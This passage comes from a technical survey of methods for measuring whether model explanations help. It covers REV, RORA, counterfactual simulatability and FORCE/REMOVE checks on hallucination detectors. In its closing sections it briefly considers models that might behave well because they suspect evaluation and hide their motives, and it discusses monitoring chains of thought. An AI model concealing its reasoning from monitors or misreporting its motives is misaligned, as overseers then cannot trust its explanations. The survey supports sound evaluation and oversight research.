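Accuracy is a coarse measure of how much a rationale helps. If a rationale raises a model's probability for the right answer from 0.55 to 0.95, the model picks the same option before and after, so accuracy doesn't change. The two remaining metrics, REV and RORA, use conditional V-information, which is computed from the model's probabilities.

A predictor's surprise at the correct label is −log p, where p is the probability it gave that label. Surprise is zero if the predictor was certain and grows as p shrinks. With natural logarithms, surprise is 0.60 at a probability of 0.55 and 0.05 at a probability of 0.95, so the rationale in this example reduces it by 0.55. Ordinary information theory measures the average reduction for an ideal predictor, which, like the ideally rational decision-maker of the previous section, gains nothing from being told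 the factors of 8,633, although most people would find them informative.

V-information replaces the ideal predictor with the best one from a chosen family V, such as all the predictors one can obtain by fine-tuning a particular language model. The conditional V-entropy of a label Y given a context C is the lowest average cost that any member of the family can achieve:

**H_V(Y | C) = min over f in V of the average of −log f(C)[Y]**

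Here f(C)[Y] is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label after reading C. The information that a rationale R adds is the reduction in this cost:

**I_V(R → Y | C) = H_V(Y | C) − H_V(Y | C, R)**

In practice, researchers fine-tune one model on C alone and another on C and R, then compare their average losses on held-out items. The result depends on the model family, as it should, because a text that helps a weak model may add no new information for a strong one.

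Written-out reasoning can increase usable information without adding facts. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) applies this idea to monitors. An ideal monitor that reads only the chain of thought can at best match an ideal monitor that reads the model's output. A practical monitor may do better with the chain of thought if the reasoning lays out something hard to extract from the output.

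V-information does not protect against leakage when C is only the question, because a restated answer is about the most usable information a text can contain. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) has the same weakness. It scores each step of a chain of thought by how much the step reduces a language model's uncertainty over the answer, so a step that states the answer will score very high. The method also averages uncertainty over everything the model might write next, so a step that makes the model confident in a wrong answer can score well.

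### REV: comparing with an empty rationale

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, deal with leakage by changing the baseline. They combine the question and its answer into a single statement, which they call a vacuous rationale. For a question about where mushrooms keep fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." It supports the answer without giving any reason for it. With B for this statement, the score is the information that the real rationale adds to it:

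**REV = I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B)**

For a single item this is log g(R, B)[Y] − log g′(B)[Y], where g is the evaluator given both texts and g′ is the one given only the vacuous rationale. A positive value means the rationale adds new support for the label, zero means it adds nothing to the restatement, and a negative value means it counts against the label.

REV's scores for human rationales differed plausibly between datasets. The rationales scored 0.79 on ECQA and 0.24 on CoS-E, which has the same kind of commonsense questions but less carefully written explanations. They scored 0.08 on e-SNLI, where many rationales do little more than fill in a template. On ECQA, REV gave the vacuous rationales low scores, while LAS and Rationale Quality gave them high ones.

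REV measures how much a rationale supports a label, but doesn't check whether the label is right or the rationale is true. Chen and colleagues scored chains of thought from GPT-3, which answered 77% of the questions correctly, and LaMDA, which answered 59% correctly. The average score was 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA, so the less accurate model scored slightly higher. The chains of thought mostly supported whatever answer the model went on to give. This is a serious limitation for oversight, because a persuasive case for a wrong answer also contains new information in its favour.

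The baseline also causes a problem when an evaluator can predict the answer from the vacuous rationale. H_V(Y | B) is then already close to zero, so even an excellent rationale can barely reduce it. *RORA* argues that REV avoids this on multiple-choice questions because its evaluators aren't given the question or the options separately, so they can't reliably identify which words of the vacuous rationale are the answer. But this means that a rationale that merely repeats the question gives the evaluators information they lack. Such a rationale scored 0.436 in one of the paper's experiments.

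### RORA: training an evaluator to ignore the leak

RORA keeps the question as the baseline and tries to remove the leak from the rationale. In principle, one would divide the rationale into a leaking part, R_L, and everything else, and then score only the rest:

**RORA = I_V(R without R_L → Y | Q)**

Natural language doesn't divide so neatly, so the method approximates this quantity in three steps.

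**Finding the leak.** A very small classifier learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. An attribution method then estimates how much each token contributes to the predictions, averages this over the whole dataset and flags every token above a threshold. The classifier is deliberately too weak to reason, so it has to rely on shortcuts, and the words that help it predict the label are likely to be leaks. This partly answers the objection about sufficient reasoning, because "89 × 97 = 8,633" is informative only to a reader who can recognise a factorisation, and the small classifier can't. The answer is weaker on a dataset where certain words go with certain labels for good reasons, because the method would flag those words too.

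A second model fills in the flagged passages again, once for each possible label, and leaves the question and the correct label unchanged. On a true-or-false question, one version of the rationale leans towards "true" and the other towards "false". If the first step flagged a word that doesn't reveal the label, the second model will usually put the same word back, because it can predict the word from the question regardless of the label.

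**Training the evaluator to disregard it.** The evaluator learns from all the versions together, under a method called invariant risk minimisation. With D_e for the version written for label e, the training objective is:

**Loss = sum over e of [ L_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w L_e(w · Φ)‖² ], evaluated at w = 1**

L_e(Φ) is the evaluator's ordinary prediction error on version D_e. The second term measures how quickly that error would change if the evaluator's output were multiplied by a number w and w moved away from 1. It is zero only when no such rescaling would improve the fit on that version. An evaluator that relied on the leaked word would be too confident on one version and wrong on the other, so it would be penalized on both. The constant λ sets the size of this penalty.

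A separate model learns to predict the label from the question alone. The final score is log p(Y | Q, R) from the trained evaluator minus log p(Y | Q) from this baseline, averaged over held-out items with their original rationales.

### The StrategyQA comparison

*RORA* tests the four metrics on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts. For one question, whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human rationale is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people and people can ride horses. The researchers made three other rationales from ones like this. The first adds "The answer is True" to the end, the second turns the question and answer into a statement, and the third consists only of "The answer is True".

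| | Human rationale | Human rationale plus answer | Question and answer as a statement | Answer only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rationale Quality | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without its three steps | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |

The metrics use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row. Rationale Quality gives the bare answer almost three times the score of the human rationale, and the human rationale with the answer added scores no higher than the bare answer. In the two columns where LAS is defined, the statement gets the higher score. LAS is undefined in the other two because every rationale there leaks. REV performs poorly on this dataset, probably because there are only two possible labels, so a declarative statement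 gives away the answer.

RORA is the only metric that scores the human rationale about the same with and without the added answer, and scores both versions well above the empty texts. This result depends on the three correction steps. Without them, as the last row shows, the bare answer scores 0.673, close to the 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) that separates a coin flip from certainty.

The correction is incomplete, though. The bare answer contains no argument and should score zero, but it scores 0.038, a third of the human rationale's score. Replacing the final evaluators with a stronger model, DeBERTaV3-large, helped considerably. The human rationale then scored 0.381 and the bare answer 0.024. On ECQA, the bare answer scored 0.025, but the restated question and answer scored 0.325, a quarter of the human rationale's 1.30.

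These results also depend on the choice of threshold and λ. A higher threshold flags fewer tokens and leaves more of the leak in place. Above a λ of about 100, the evaluator starts to ignore useful content too, and all the scores drift towards zero. The method worked over a fairly wide range between these extremes, but a user with a new dataset would have to find that range again. Synthetic leaks like those in the table are a good way to check the settings, because the correct ordering is known in advance.

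### Why masking the answer fails

A simpler method would replace every flagged word with a blank and score what remains. *RORA* reports that models in pilot experiments learned to extract information from the blanks. English grammar makes the missing words easy to guess. In "Napoleon ___ visit Japan", an affirmative sentence would use "visited" instead of "visit", so the missing words are almost certainly "did not". The position of the blanks can also be informative if the small classifier tends to flag different words in rationales for "true" and for "false". This is the reason for averaging each token's contribution over the whole dataset before flagging anything.

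Training on the original and blanked-out texts together doesn't solve the problem either, even with the penalty for relying on features that change between versions. In a small example constructed in the paper, the real evidence makes "true" 90% likely, while a visible leak makes it certain. The best rule for an evaluator on both sets of texts is to follow the leak when it is visible and use the evidence when it is blanked out. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage this rule, and rationales that leak still score higher. The evaluator can learn to discount leaks only if its training data includes some that point to the wrong label.

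### Agreement with human ratings

Human ratings may be a flawed test of these metrics because leakage may influence the raters too. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings of explanations on a five-point scale, and LAS scores did not correlate well with them. On both datasets, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could recover the output from the explanation alone, although the instructions had told raters to give low marks to explanations that only repeated the answer. Good explanations usually leak as well, so the result doesn't prove that raters were rewarding leakage, but it does make agreement with ordinary quality ratings weak evidence that a metric has discounted leakage.

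When the three researchers acted as simulators, their item-level scores had a rank correlation with the automatic ones of 0.29 for LAS and 0.53 for the leakage indicator. The researchers and the automatic simulator therefore agreed more on whether a text gave away the output than on whether it helped.

In a later study, Chen and colleagues asked raters directly whether each rationale justified the answer and, if so, how much new information it added. Over 230 ECQA questions, REV ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as the raters did, while LAS and Rationale Quality reversed two of them. On a separate set of GPT-3 rationales, the sign of REV matched people's judgement of whether the rationale supported the answer 80% of the time. Rationale Quality was exactly zero for 60% of those rationales, and LAS for 56%. A zero could mean either that the rationale failed to help or that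 the model already knew the answer.

*RORA* examined similar questions using rationales that four language models had written for StrategyQA. Its scores ranked the four models in the same order as the raters did, but so did plain Rationale Quality, so the ranking is little evidence about whether correcting for leakage helps. On individual rationales, which are a harder test, RORA's correlation with the ratings was 0.36 and REV's was 0.05. RORA's correlation accounts for about 13% of the variation in ratings, which may be enough to compare large collections of rationales but isn't enough to accept or reject a single one. REV's poor result here is consistent with its good result on ECQA, since its baseline works badly with true-or-false labels.

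### The metrics and current models

These results come from older, smaller models, so the scores can't be carried over to a modern judge. The LAS simulator and the models behind Rationale Quality were versions of T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters, and REV and RORA also used small fine-tuned evaluators. A stronger simulator will answer more questions without a rationale, which leaves less room for any rationale to help. It will also derive more answers from the rationale alone, so LAS would class more good arguments as leaks and its non-leaking group would shrink further.

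Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found the first of these problems with four current open-weight models as simulators. Each simulator studied examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicted the classifier's output on new texts. The new texts had no explanations, so the simulator could not copy an answer from one. Tests on altered questions, such as those in Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), share this safeguard. The classifier was wrong on half of the new texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 from the task description and class names alone. They must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were hard for both. Explanations added little to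 these scores and didn't help one of the four simulators.

The usual remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator must learn each label's meaning from the examples. With the names replaced, Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for a text that the classifier had labelled Class_0. It contained no information about how the classifier works, yet it scored higher than every genuine method of the same type that they tested, because it revealed what Class_0 stood for. Disguising the words in the explanations wouldn't fully solve this, since a synonym reveals the same thing. They recommend including a deliberately leaky explanation in any such comparison, as *RORA* did with "The answer is True". If the leaky explanation scores highest, the ranking isn't measuring explanation quality.

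*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which tests language models as judges of paired answers, uses the name "Rationale Quality" in a second sense, for a yes-or-no verdict from another model on the judge's stated reasons. This grader is given the question and both answers, is told which answer is better, and checks whether the reasons identify a specific and substantive difference between them. A bare restatement such as "Answer A is more accurate" scores zero. This method assesses the content of the argument directly, without the subtraction. But because the grader is told the right answer, and the score covers only cases where the judge chose correctly, it can't show whether the same reasons would have helped a reader who was still undecided.

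## Testing explanations on questions they do not answer

It is hard to discount a restated answer when the simulator has to predict that same answer. Counterfactual simulatability avoids this by changing the question. A model answers a question and explains its answer, then separately answers an altered version of the question. A simulator, usually another language model, tries to predict the new answer, first without the explanation and then with it. If the explanation describes how the model decides, it should improve the prediction.

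In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth set this out as a protocol with two phases. Let x be the original question, y the model's answer, e its explanation, x′ the altered question and y′ the model's answer to that. The simulator P makes two predictions of y′:

- without the explanation, ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)
- with the explanation, ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

**Simulatability gain = share of pairs where ŷ₂ = y′ − share of pairs where ŷ₁ = y′**

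The old answer y appears in both phases, so the gain is a form of argument lift. An explanation that contains only "the answer is y" gives the simulator no new information.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model's original answer isn't enough to predict its answer to an altered question. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. She had a bachelor's degree, a low salary, an entry-level sales post and at most two years at the company. GPT-5.2 gave her short tenure as the strongest risk, while Sonnet cited the low pay and junior post for someone of her age and education. In the altered question, she had a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet still predicted that she would leave.

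The two models' old answers were identical, so the simulators needed the explanations to tell which model would change its answer. The longer tenure removed GPT-5.2's main reason, while the higher degree strengthened Sonnet's. All five simulators predicted both models correctly from the models' own explanations. When the researchers swapped the explanations, all five were wrong about both models.

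Leaving the old answer out of the first phase can badly distort the result. When Mayne and colleagues did this with the Qwen 3 models, the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, seemed to have the most helpful explanations in the family. With the old answer visible in both phases, its gain was the lowest of all 18 models in the study. Qwen3-0.6B chose the same option almost every time, so the simulator could predict most of its answers from a single old one.

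### When copying the old answer works

Leakage is still possible if most changes to a question leave the model's answer unchanged, because a simulator can then score well by repeating the original answer. An explanation that only makes that answer sound more certain will raise the score by encouraging the simulator to copy it.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) planted cues in exam questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option, and asked a simulator what the model would answer without the cue. One set of cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers only 16% of the time, so a simulator that always predicted "no change" would be right 84% of the time without reading any reasoning.

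One remedy is to score the simulator by its G-mean. To calculate it, take the share of changed answers that the simulator predicted would change, multiply it by the share of unchanged answers that it predicted would stay the same, and take the square root. A simulator that always predicts "no change" catches none of the changes, so its G-mean is zero. Other remedies are to test equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, or to report accuracy on each group separately.

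A simulator that tends to agree with the model can also succeed by answering the altered question itself. For their more general alterations, Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the model and the simulator gave different answers. The simulator then has to rely on something other than its own answer, though it can still copy.

The explanation may even contain the new answer. In Hong and Roth's reading experiment, the altered question was another question about the same passage. One asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the explanation given to the simulator, the passage didn't mention that office, only an Office of Western Medicine. The simulator correctly changed its prediction from a date to "no answer". But the explanation had already answered the new question, so the simulator didn't need to learn anything about how the model decides.

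### Evidence from structured decisions

Mayne and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 18 models, five simulators and 7,000 pairs of questions. Six of their seven datasets were tables of records, which they turned into short descriptions with a two-option question, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The altered question described another real record that differed from the first in at most two features. The seventh was a set of dilemmas about driverless cars.

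Explanations from all 18 models raised simulator accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The researchers also calculated a normalized simulatability gain, which is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible. GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%, so the normalized gain was (82.05 − 72.50) / (100 − 72.50) = 0.35. This means the explanations removed about a third of the simulators' errors.

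How much of this came from copying is unclear. The researchers balanced the records by their correct labels, which doesn't guarantee a balance between answers the model kept and answers it changed. Without explanations, the simulators often predicted changes that didn't happen. The simulator gpt-oss-20b did so for 35.4% of the answers that stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 18.2%. It therefore improved by 17.2 points on unchanged answers, compared with 10.9 points overall. If more than about 63% of answers stayed the same, explanations must have made it worse at predicting real changes.

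The table shows what would follow if 80% had stayed the same. The first and third rows use the published figures, and the other two depend on that assumption.

| Accuracy of gpt-oss-20b | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers that stayed the same | 64.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed | 76.1% | 61.8% |
| All answers | 66.9% | 77.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70.4% | 71.8% |

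Under this assumption, counting both kinds of answer equally removes nearly all of the gain. If only half the answers had stayed the same, the gain under equal weighting would be the full 10.9 points.

The best evidence that the explanations did more than encourage copying comes from a test that swapped them. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. Since both explanations defended the same original answer, they should have encouraged copying to a similar degree. The models' own explanations still produced a higher normalized gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

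The advantage is consistent but small, and about nine tenths of the gain remained after the swap. Some of the remaining gain may reflect real insight, because models from different companies could decide on similar grounds. But that gain can't be attributed to a model's access to its own workings.

The averages also hide some bad failures. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car go straight and kill four men, explaining that it preferred not to swerve into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Across the models, between 5% and 15% of explanations left all five simulators with the wrong prediction.

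### Other questions and human simulators

Hong and Roth (2026, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*) examined how the choice of alteration affects the result. They used seven sets of altered yes-or-no questions. Language models wrote three of the sets, and the other four followed ideas from pragmatics, the study of how context and implication affect meaning. For instance, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?"

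Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model judge by about 31 points on average, and that of a stronger one by about 15. These gains may partly come from the judges guessing more often, because they first had to decide whether they could infer an answer at all. On one set, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The effect on people was much smaller. Twenty-eight participants predicted GPT-4's answers, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a detail that was irrelevant to the new question. One inferred that the model would call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous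 jobs.

The model judges and the participants made the same prediction only about 60% of the time. With two possible answers, this is weak agreement, so a gain for a model judge is poor evidence of whether people would benefit.

Explanations also made the model judges less likely to repeat the old answer, especially when that answer was wrong. On the variants written by language models, repetition of GPT-4's wrong answers fell by 20 to 30 points. In the experiment with structured records, however, explanations made simulators more likely to stick with the old answer when it had not changed. Overall accuracy can't show which of these effects produced a gain.

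In their reading experiment, Hong and Roth compared models' own explanations with feature attributions, which estimate how much each part of the passage affected the answer. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, had to match the model's new answer exactly. The experiment used 1,204 pairs of questions and three models to predict.

| Explanation shown | Gain in exact matches (points) |
|---|---:|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
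| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by a model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A plain template quoting one sentence did far better than smoother wording, so fluency wasn't the reason. But much of the advantage of the chains of thought came from the information they contained about the passage. Llama's reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 points when the simulator predicted Llama's answers, and by 18.2 points on average when it predicted the other two models' answers. Any model that had read the passage carefully could therefore have provided most of the benefit.

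### Evidence from unexpected behaviour

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit in a less tidy setting, using prompts taken mostly from real user conversations. The researchers looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses, and an investigating model then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters to a and b reduced this to 1 of 30.

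A simulator saw the conversation and a description of an edit, and judged whether the edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The frequency had changed by at least 50 points in cases where the correct answer was "yes", and by at most 15 where it was "no". There were roughly as many "yes" cases as "no" cases, so always answering "no" would score about 50%. The model that described the edits didn't know their results, so its wording couldn't reveal them.

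Karvonen and colleagues tested five simulators, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from the original Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the simulators' predictions over the conversation alone. After the researchers trained both models on the investigators' findings about what had caused their behaviour, the models' explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate. The researchers attribute the harm to confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation, so believing these claims was more likely to make their predictions worse.

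Training has worked better when the explanation has less to cover. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state rules about which requests it would refuse. With these rules, a separate auditor model's success at predicting refusals rose from 36% to 92%. The rules only had to distinguish refusing from complying within broad categories of request.

Hase and Potts found a similar contrast within one study. Training improved the simulator's G-mean by 35 points on planted cues, but its accuracy by only 2 points on more general alterations. The training examples for the cues included reasoning that a model had rewritten to state that the cue influenced the answer. Each question had two options, so this admission also revealed what the answering model would choose without the cue, but no single admission could reveal its answer to an arbitrary new question.

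### What could explain the disagreement

The split can't be due to which model was explained, because Qwen3-8B appears on both sides. Its explanations raised accuracy from 72.2% to 80.3% in the experiment with structured records, but didn't raise it on unexpected behaviour.

Simulator strength explains part of the pattern. The two strongest simulators that Mayne and colleagues used gained about 5 points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. But Gemma-3-12B, a weaker simulator, gained nothing from the original models' explanations in the study of unexpected behaviour. If strength were the main cause, it should have gained the most.

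The difference in tasks is more convincing, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest it themselves. A structured record has between 8 and 13 features, so an explanation that lists the important ones has a good chance of mentioning whichever feature changes. A conversation contains many more possible causes. The researchers had also selected behaviour that looked surprising, which an obvious explanation is more likely to get wrong. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. Its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity, but when the show was moved from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses.

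How researchers alter questions also affects what they are testing. With structured records, the normalized gain fell as the altered record moved further from the original. If the new question is too distant, predicting the answer requires knowledge of the model's beliefs about the world as well as its reasoning. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that explains why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. This explanation doesn't help a simulator predict whether the model would say a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. In the conversations, by contrast, the investigator had thought every edit worth trying, including those that had no effect, so a merely plausible explanation did little to help the simulator separate the ineffective edits from the real causes.

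Balance may matter as much as the task, because the study that found no uplift had removed the reward for copying and the study with the positive result had not. Separate results for kept and changed answers in the structured records would show how much of the disagreement this difference explains.

### Predictable reasoning can be wrong

Counterfactual simulatability measures whether an explanation reveals how a model decides, regardless of whether it decides well. Suppose a model believes that reducing a vibration's amplitude always lowers its frequency. If it states this rule and applies it consistently, its explanation will predict its answers perfectly, including the wrong ones. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped simulators most when models expressed high confidence. The gain was 11.9 points, though only 57% of those answers were correct. For the much smaller number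 of low-confidence answers, the gain was 4.5 points and 68% were correct.

A sound argument can also score zero on simulatability gain. "89 × 97 = 8,633" proves that 8,633 isn't prime, but it barely helps a simulator predict what the model will say about 8,639. The proof should still matter to a judge deciding whether to accept the original answer.

The test also requires the researcher to run the altered question, which reveals the result without an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat the test as a proxy for cases that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being evaluated. Extrapolating to those cases is risky if the model has a reason to hide its motives. The models in these experiments had no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations would still be informative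 if they had one.

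## Removing or replacing the answer in a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace can be thousands of words long and end with a single line that states the answer, such as "The answer is 240". Researchers can test whether a judge uses more than that line by editing it and leaving the reasoning steps unchanged.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave language models school mathematics problems with finished solutions and asked for the answers. Garcia put errors into the last third of each solution, for example by adding one to its numbers. When these errors also changed the answer line, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia deleted the answer lines before adding the errors, accuracy fell by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%. Most of the original drop therefore came from altering the stated answer.

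A more direct test kept the steps correct but ended the solution with a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. The smaller models copied the final answer line when it was there, though they didn't always need it. Qwen 2.5-3B had scored 96% without it. Garcia also recommends testing each model on the question alone, because errors in a solution can't do much harm to a model that doesn't need it.

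### FORCE and REMOVE

Copying is harder to spot when the reader gives a score instead of an answer. A hallucination detector, for example, estimates how likely a model's response is to be wrong, and many detectors now take the whole reasoning trace as input. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) propose two tests of whether such a detector depends on the final answer:

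- **FORCE** replaces the final answer of every trace with the correct one, in a uniform format.
- **REMOVE** deletes the steps that announce an answer.

Neither edit changes the rest of the reasoning or the label. Under FORCE, a trace that originally reached a wrong answer is still labeled wrong, even though its last line is now correct.

Under both tests, a detector that relies on the reasoning should still separate the originally wrong traces from the right ones, because the mistakes remain in the text. A detector that relies on the final answer should fall to chance, because FORCE makes every trace end with the correct answer and REMOVE leaves no stated answer.

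FORCE can also create a new clue. If a trace ends with "336 − 96 = 250" and FORCE adds "The answer is 240", a detector can detect the mismatch without checking the subtraction. Traces that were already correct have no such mismatch, so simply comparing the last two lines could produce a high score. REMOVE leaves no announced answer to compare, which is a good reason to run both tests.

### How the detectors responded

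Zollicoffer and colleagues used four benchmarks: tracking objects as people swap them, graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and judging causal claims. Five models, including Gemma-3-27B, GPT-OSS-120B and Amazon's Nova Pro, wrote ten traces for each question. Seven existing detectors and the researchers' own, TRACT, scored the same traces.

The results are AUC (area under the curve) scores. AUC is the probability, in percent, that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 50, and a detector below 50 tends to get the order backwards. The table gives the scores on Gemma-3-27B's traces for two of the benchmarks.

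| Detector | GPQA, FORCE | GPQA, REMOVE | MATH-500, FORCE | MATH-500, REMOVE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact-match repetition | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 55.44 |
| Semantic negentropy | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 61.32 |
| RACE | 24.28 | 59.01 | 36.88 | 70.02 |
| Semantic embedding uncertainty | 49.82 | 59.61 | 59.28 | 68.81 |
| Non-contradiction | 56.29 | 55.59 | 70.18 | 70.11 |
| BERTScore consistency | 64.48 | 64.46 | 59.06 | 58.40 |
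| Cosine similarity | 60.92 | 60.79 | 69.14 | 69.46 |
| TRACT | 73.93 | 73.93 | 79.68 | 79.63 |

Exact-match repetition measures how often the ten final answers are identical. FORCE makes them identical for every question, so every question gets the same score and the AUC must be 50. Semantic negentropy, which groups responses by meaning, also had an AUC of exactly 50 under FORCE for every model and benchmark.

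RACE combines several signals, including whether the ten lines of reasoning agree and whether the reasoning fits the answer. Its AUC of 24.28 on GPQA means it usually rated the originally wrong responses as more trustworthy than the right ones. Reversing its verdicts would have given an AUC of about 76, so after the edit the score still separated right from wrong responses, but in the opposite direction. On the object-tracking problems, RACE scored 76.17 under FORCE and 54.67 under REMOVE. Noticing when the inserted answer clashes with the reasoning could explain this pattern, but it can't explain the GPQA result.

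The non-contradiction, BERTScore and cosine-similarity detectors compare the ten responses with one another, and their scores in the table barely differ between the two tests. Editing one line has little effect on how similar long texts are, so a detector's scores can stay stable even if it doesn't check any steps.

### Why a detector can pass without checking the steps

TRACT, for example, uses surface features such as the number of question marks, the length of steps, and whether words like "maybe" and "hmm" become more frequent as the trace goes on. It also measures how much vocabulary the ten traces share. It would rate a mistake as sound if the model stated it confidently in all ten traces. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that TRACT doesn't prove anything correct, and they present FORCE and REMOVE as necessary but not sufficient checks.

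Much of TRACT's stability comes from discarding answer announcements before it computes features. Its FORCE and REMOVE scores are identical in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. But the two scores can agree and still differ from the score on unedited traces. For GPT-OSS-120B on MATH-500, TRACT scored 81.32 on the unedited traces and about 69 after either edit, which suggests that some of its signal came from text that the edits changed. A stable score can also be a poor one. On Nova Pro's object-tracking traces, TRACT scored 44.59 under both tests, which is worse than guessing.

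The labels can also miss invalid reasoning, because they record only whether the answer was right. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic word problems in which a program can check every step. The training solutions were all valid and had at most 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376).

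About half of those 750 traces had no grammatical or arithmetic errors, and most of these went wrong by using the wrong quantity in a step. In one of the paper's examples, a step that should add the number of a manatee's salivary glands to another organ count could instead add the number of manatees in a marsh. Both numbers are 21, so the total would still be right. A detector that caught this critical trace would lose marks under FORCE and REMOVE because the response is labelled correct. These models are much smaller than current ones, so the 31.6% figure can't be assumed to hold for current models, but the labelling problem applies to any test that scores detectors only on whether the answer was right.

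A detector that fails the tests can still be useful. When ten attempts reach the same answer, that is evidence that the answer is right. Adding exact-match repetition to TRACT raised its AUC on Nemotron-30B's unedited object-tracking traces from 84.05 to 97.21. A detector that relies on agreement may be good at finding wrong answers, but its score isn't evidence that anyone has checked the reasoning.

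### What deletion leaves behind

On Nemotron-30B's MATH-500 traces, semantic negentropy scored exactly 50 under FORCE and 79.72 under REMOVE. The higher score might reflect differences in the reasoning, or answers that were still recoverable from the remaining text. The REMOVE result can't show which, because deleting the announcement of an answer rarely removes the answer completely.

Take a question about a school that buys 14 boxes of 24 pencils and gives away 96. How many are left: 216, 240, 336 or 432? A model writes:

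- 14 × 24 = 336
- 336 − 96 = 240
- The answer is 240.

| What the researcher deletes | How a reader can still find the answer |
|---|---|
| The last line | Copy the last value, 240 |
| Every "240" | Work out 336 − 96 |
| The last line and the whole second step | Take the 96 in the question from 336 |

Another trace might reach the answer by elimination: "336 is the number bought, so it's too high. 432 is more than the school ever had. 216 would mean it gave away 120." The number 240 doesn't appear, but it is the only option left.

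The leak checker in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* would flag "336 − 96" because the expression equals the answer. It would allow "find 14 × 24, then subtract the pencils given away", although this leaves a capable reader little to work out. It also checks each hint separately, so it can miss an answer that is revealed only by combining several hints. *RORA* found that leaving blanks in place of deleted words adds another clue.

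Deleting more text brings the opposite risk. If the model had written "336 − 96 = 250", the second step would contain the only mistake in the trace. Removing that step would leave one correct multiplication, and a detector that found no error would be right about the remaining text but still be scored as wrong. Zollicoffer and colleagues divide traces into steps mainly at blank lines, so if a model states its answer in the same paragraph as its last calculation, deleting that step removes both. A lower score after deletion could therefore mean that the detector had relied on the answer or on the deleted reasoning.

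### Stopping the trace before the answer appears

A researcher can also cut the trace off before the answer appears. In *Reasoning that Travels*, one model writes a trace and a weaker model, the receiver, tries to solve the same problem using part of that trace. The researchers divided each trace into ten segments of similar length and showed the receiver the first segment, then the first two, and so on.

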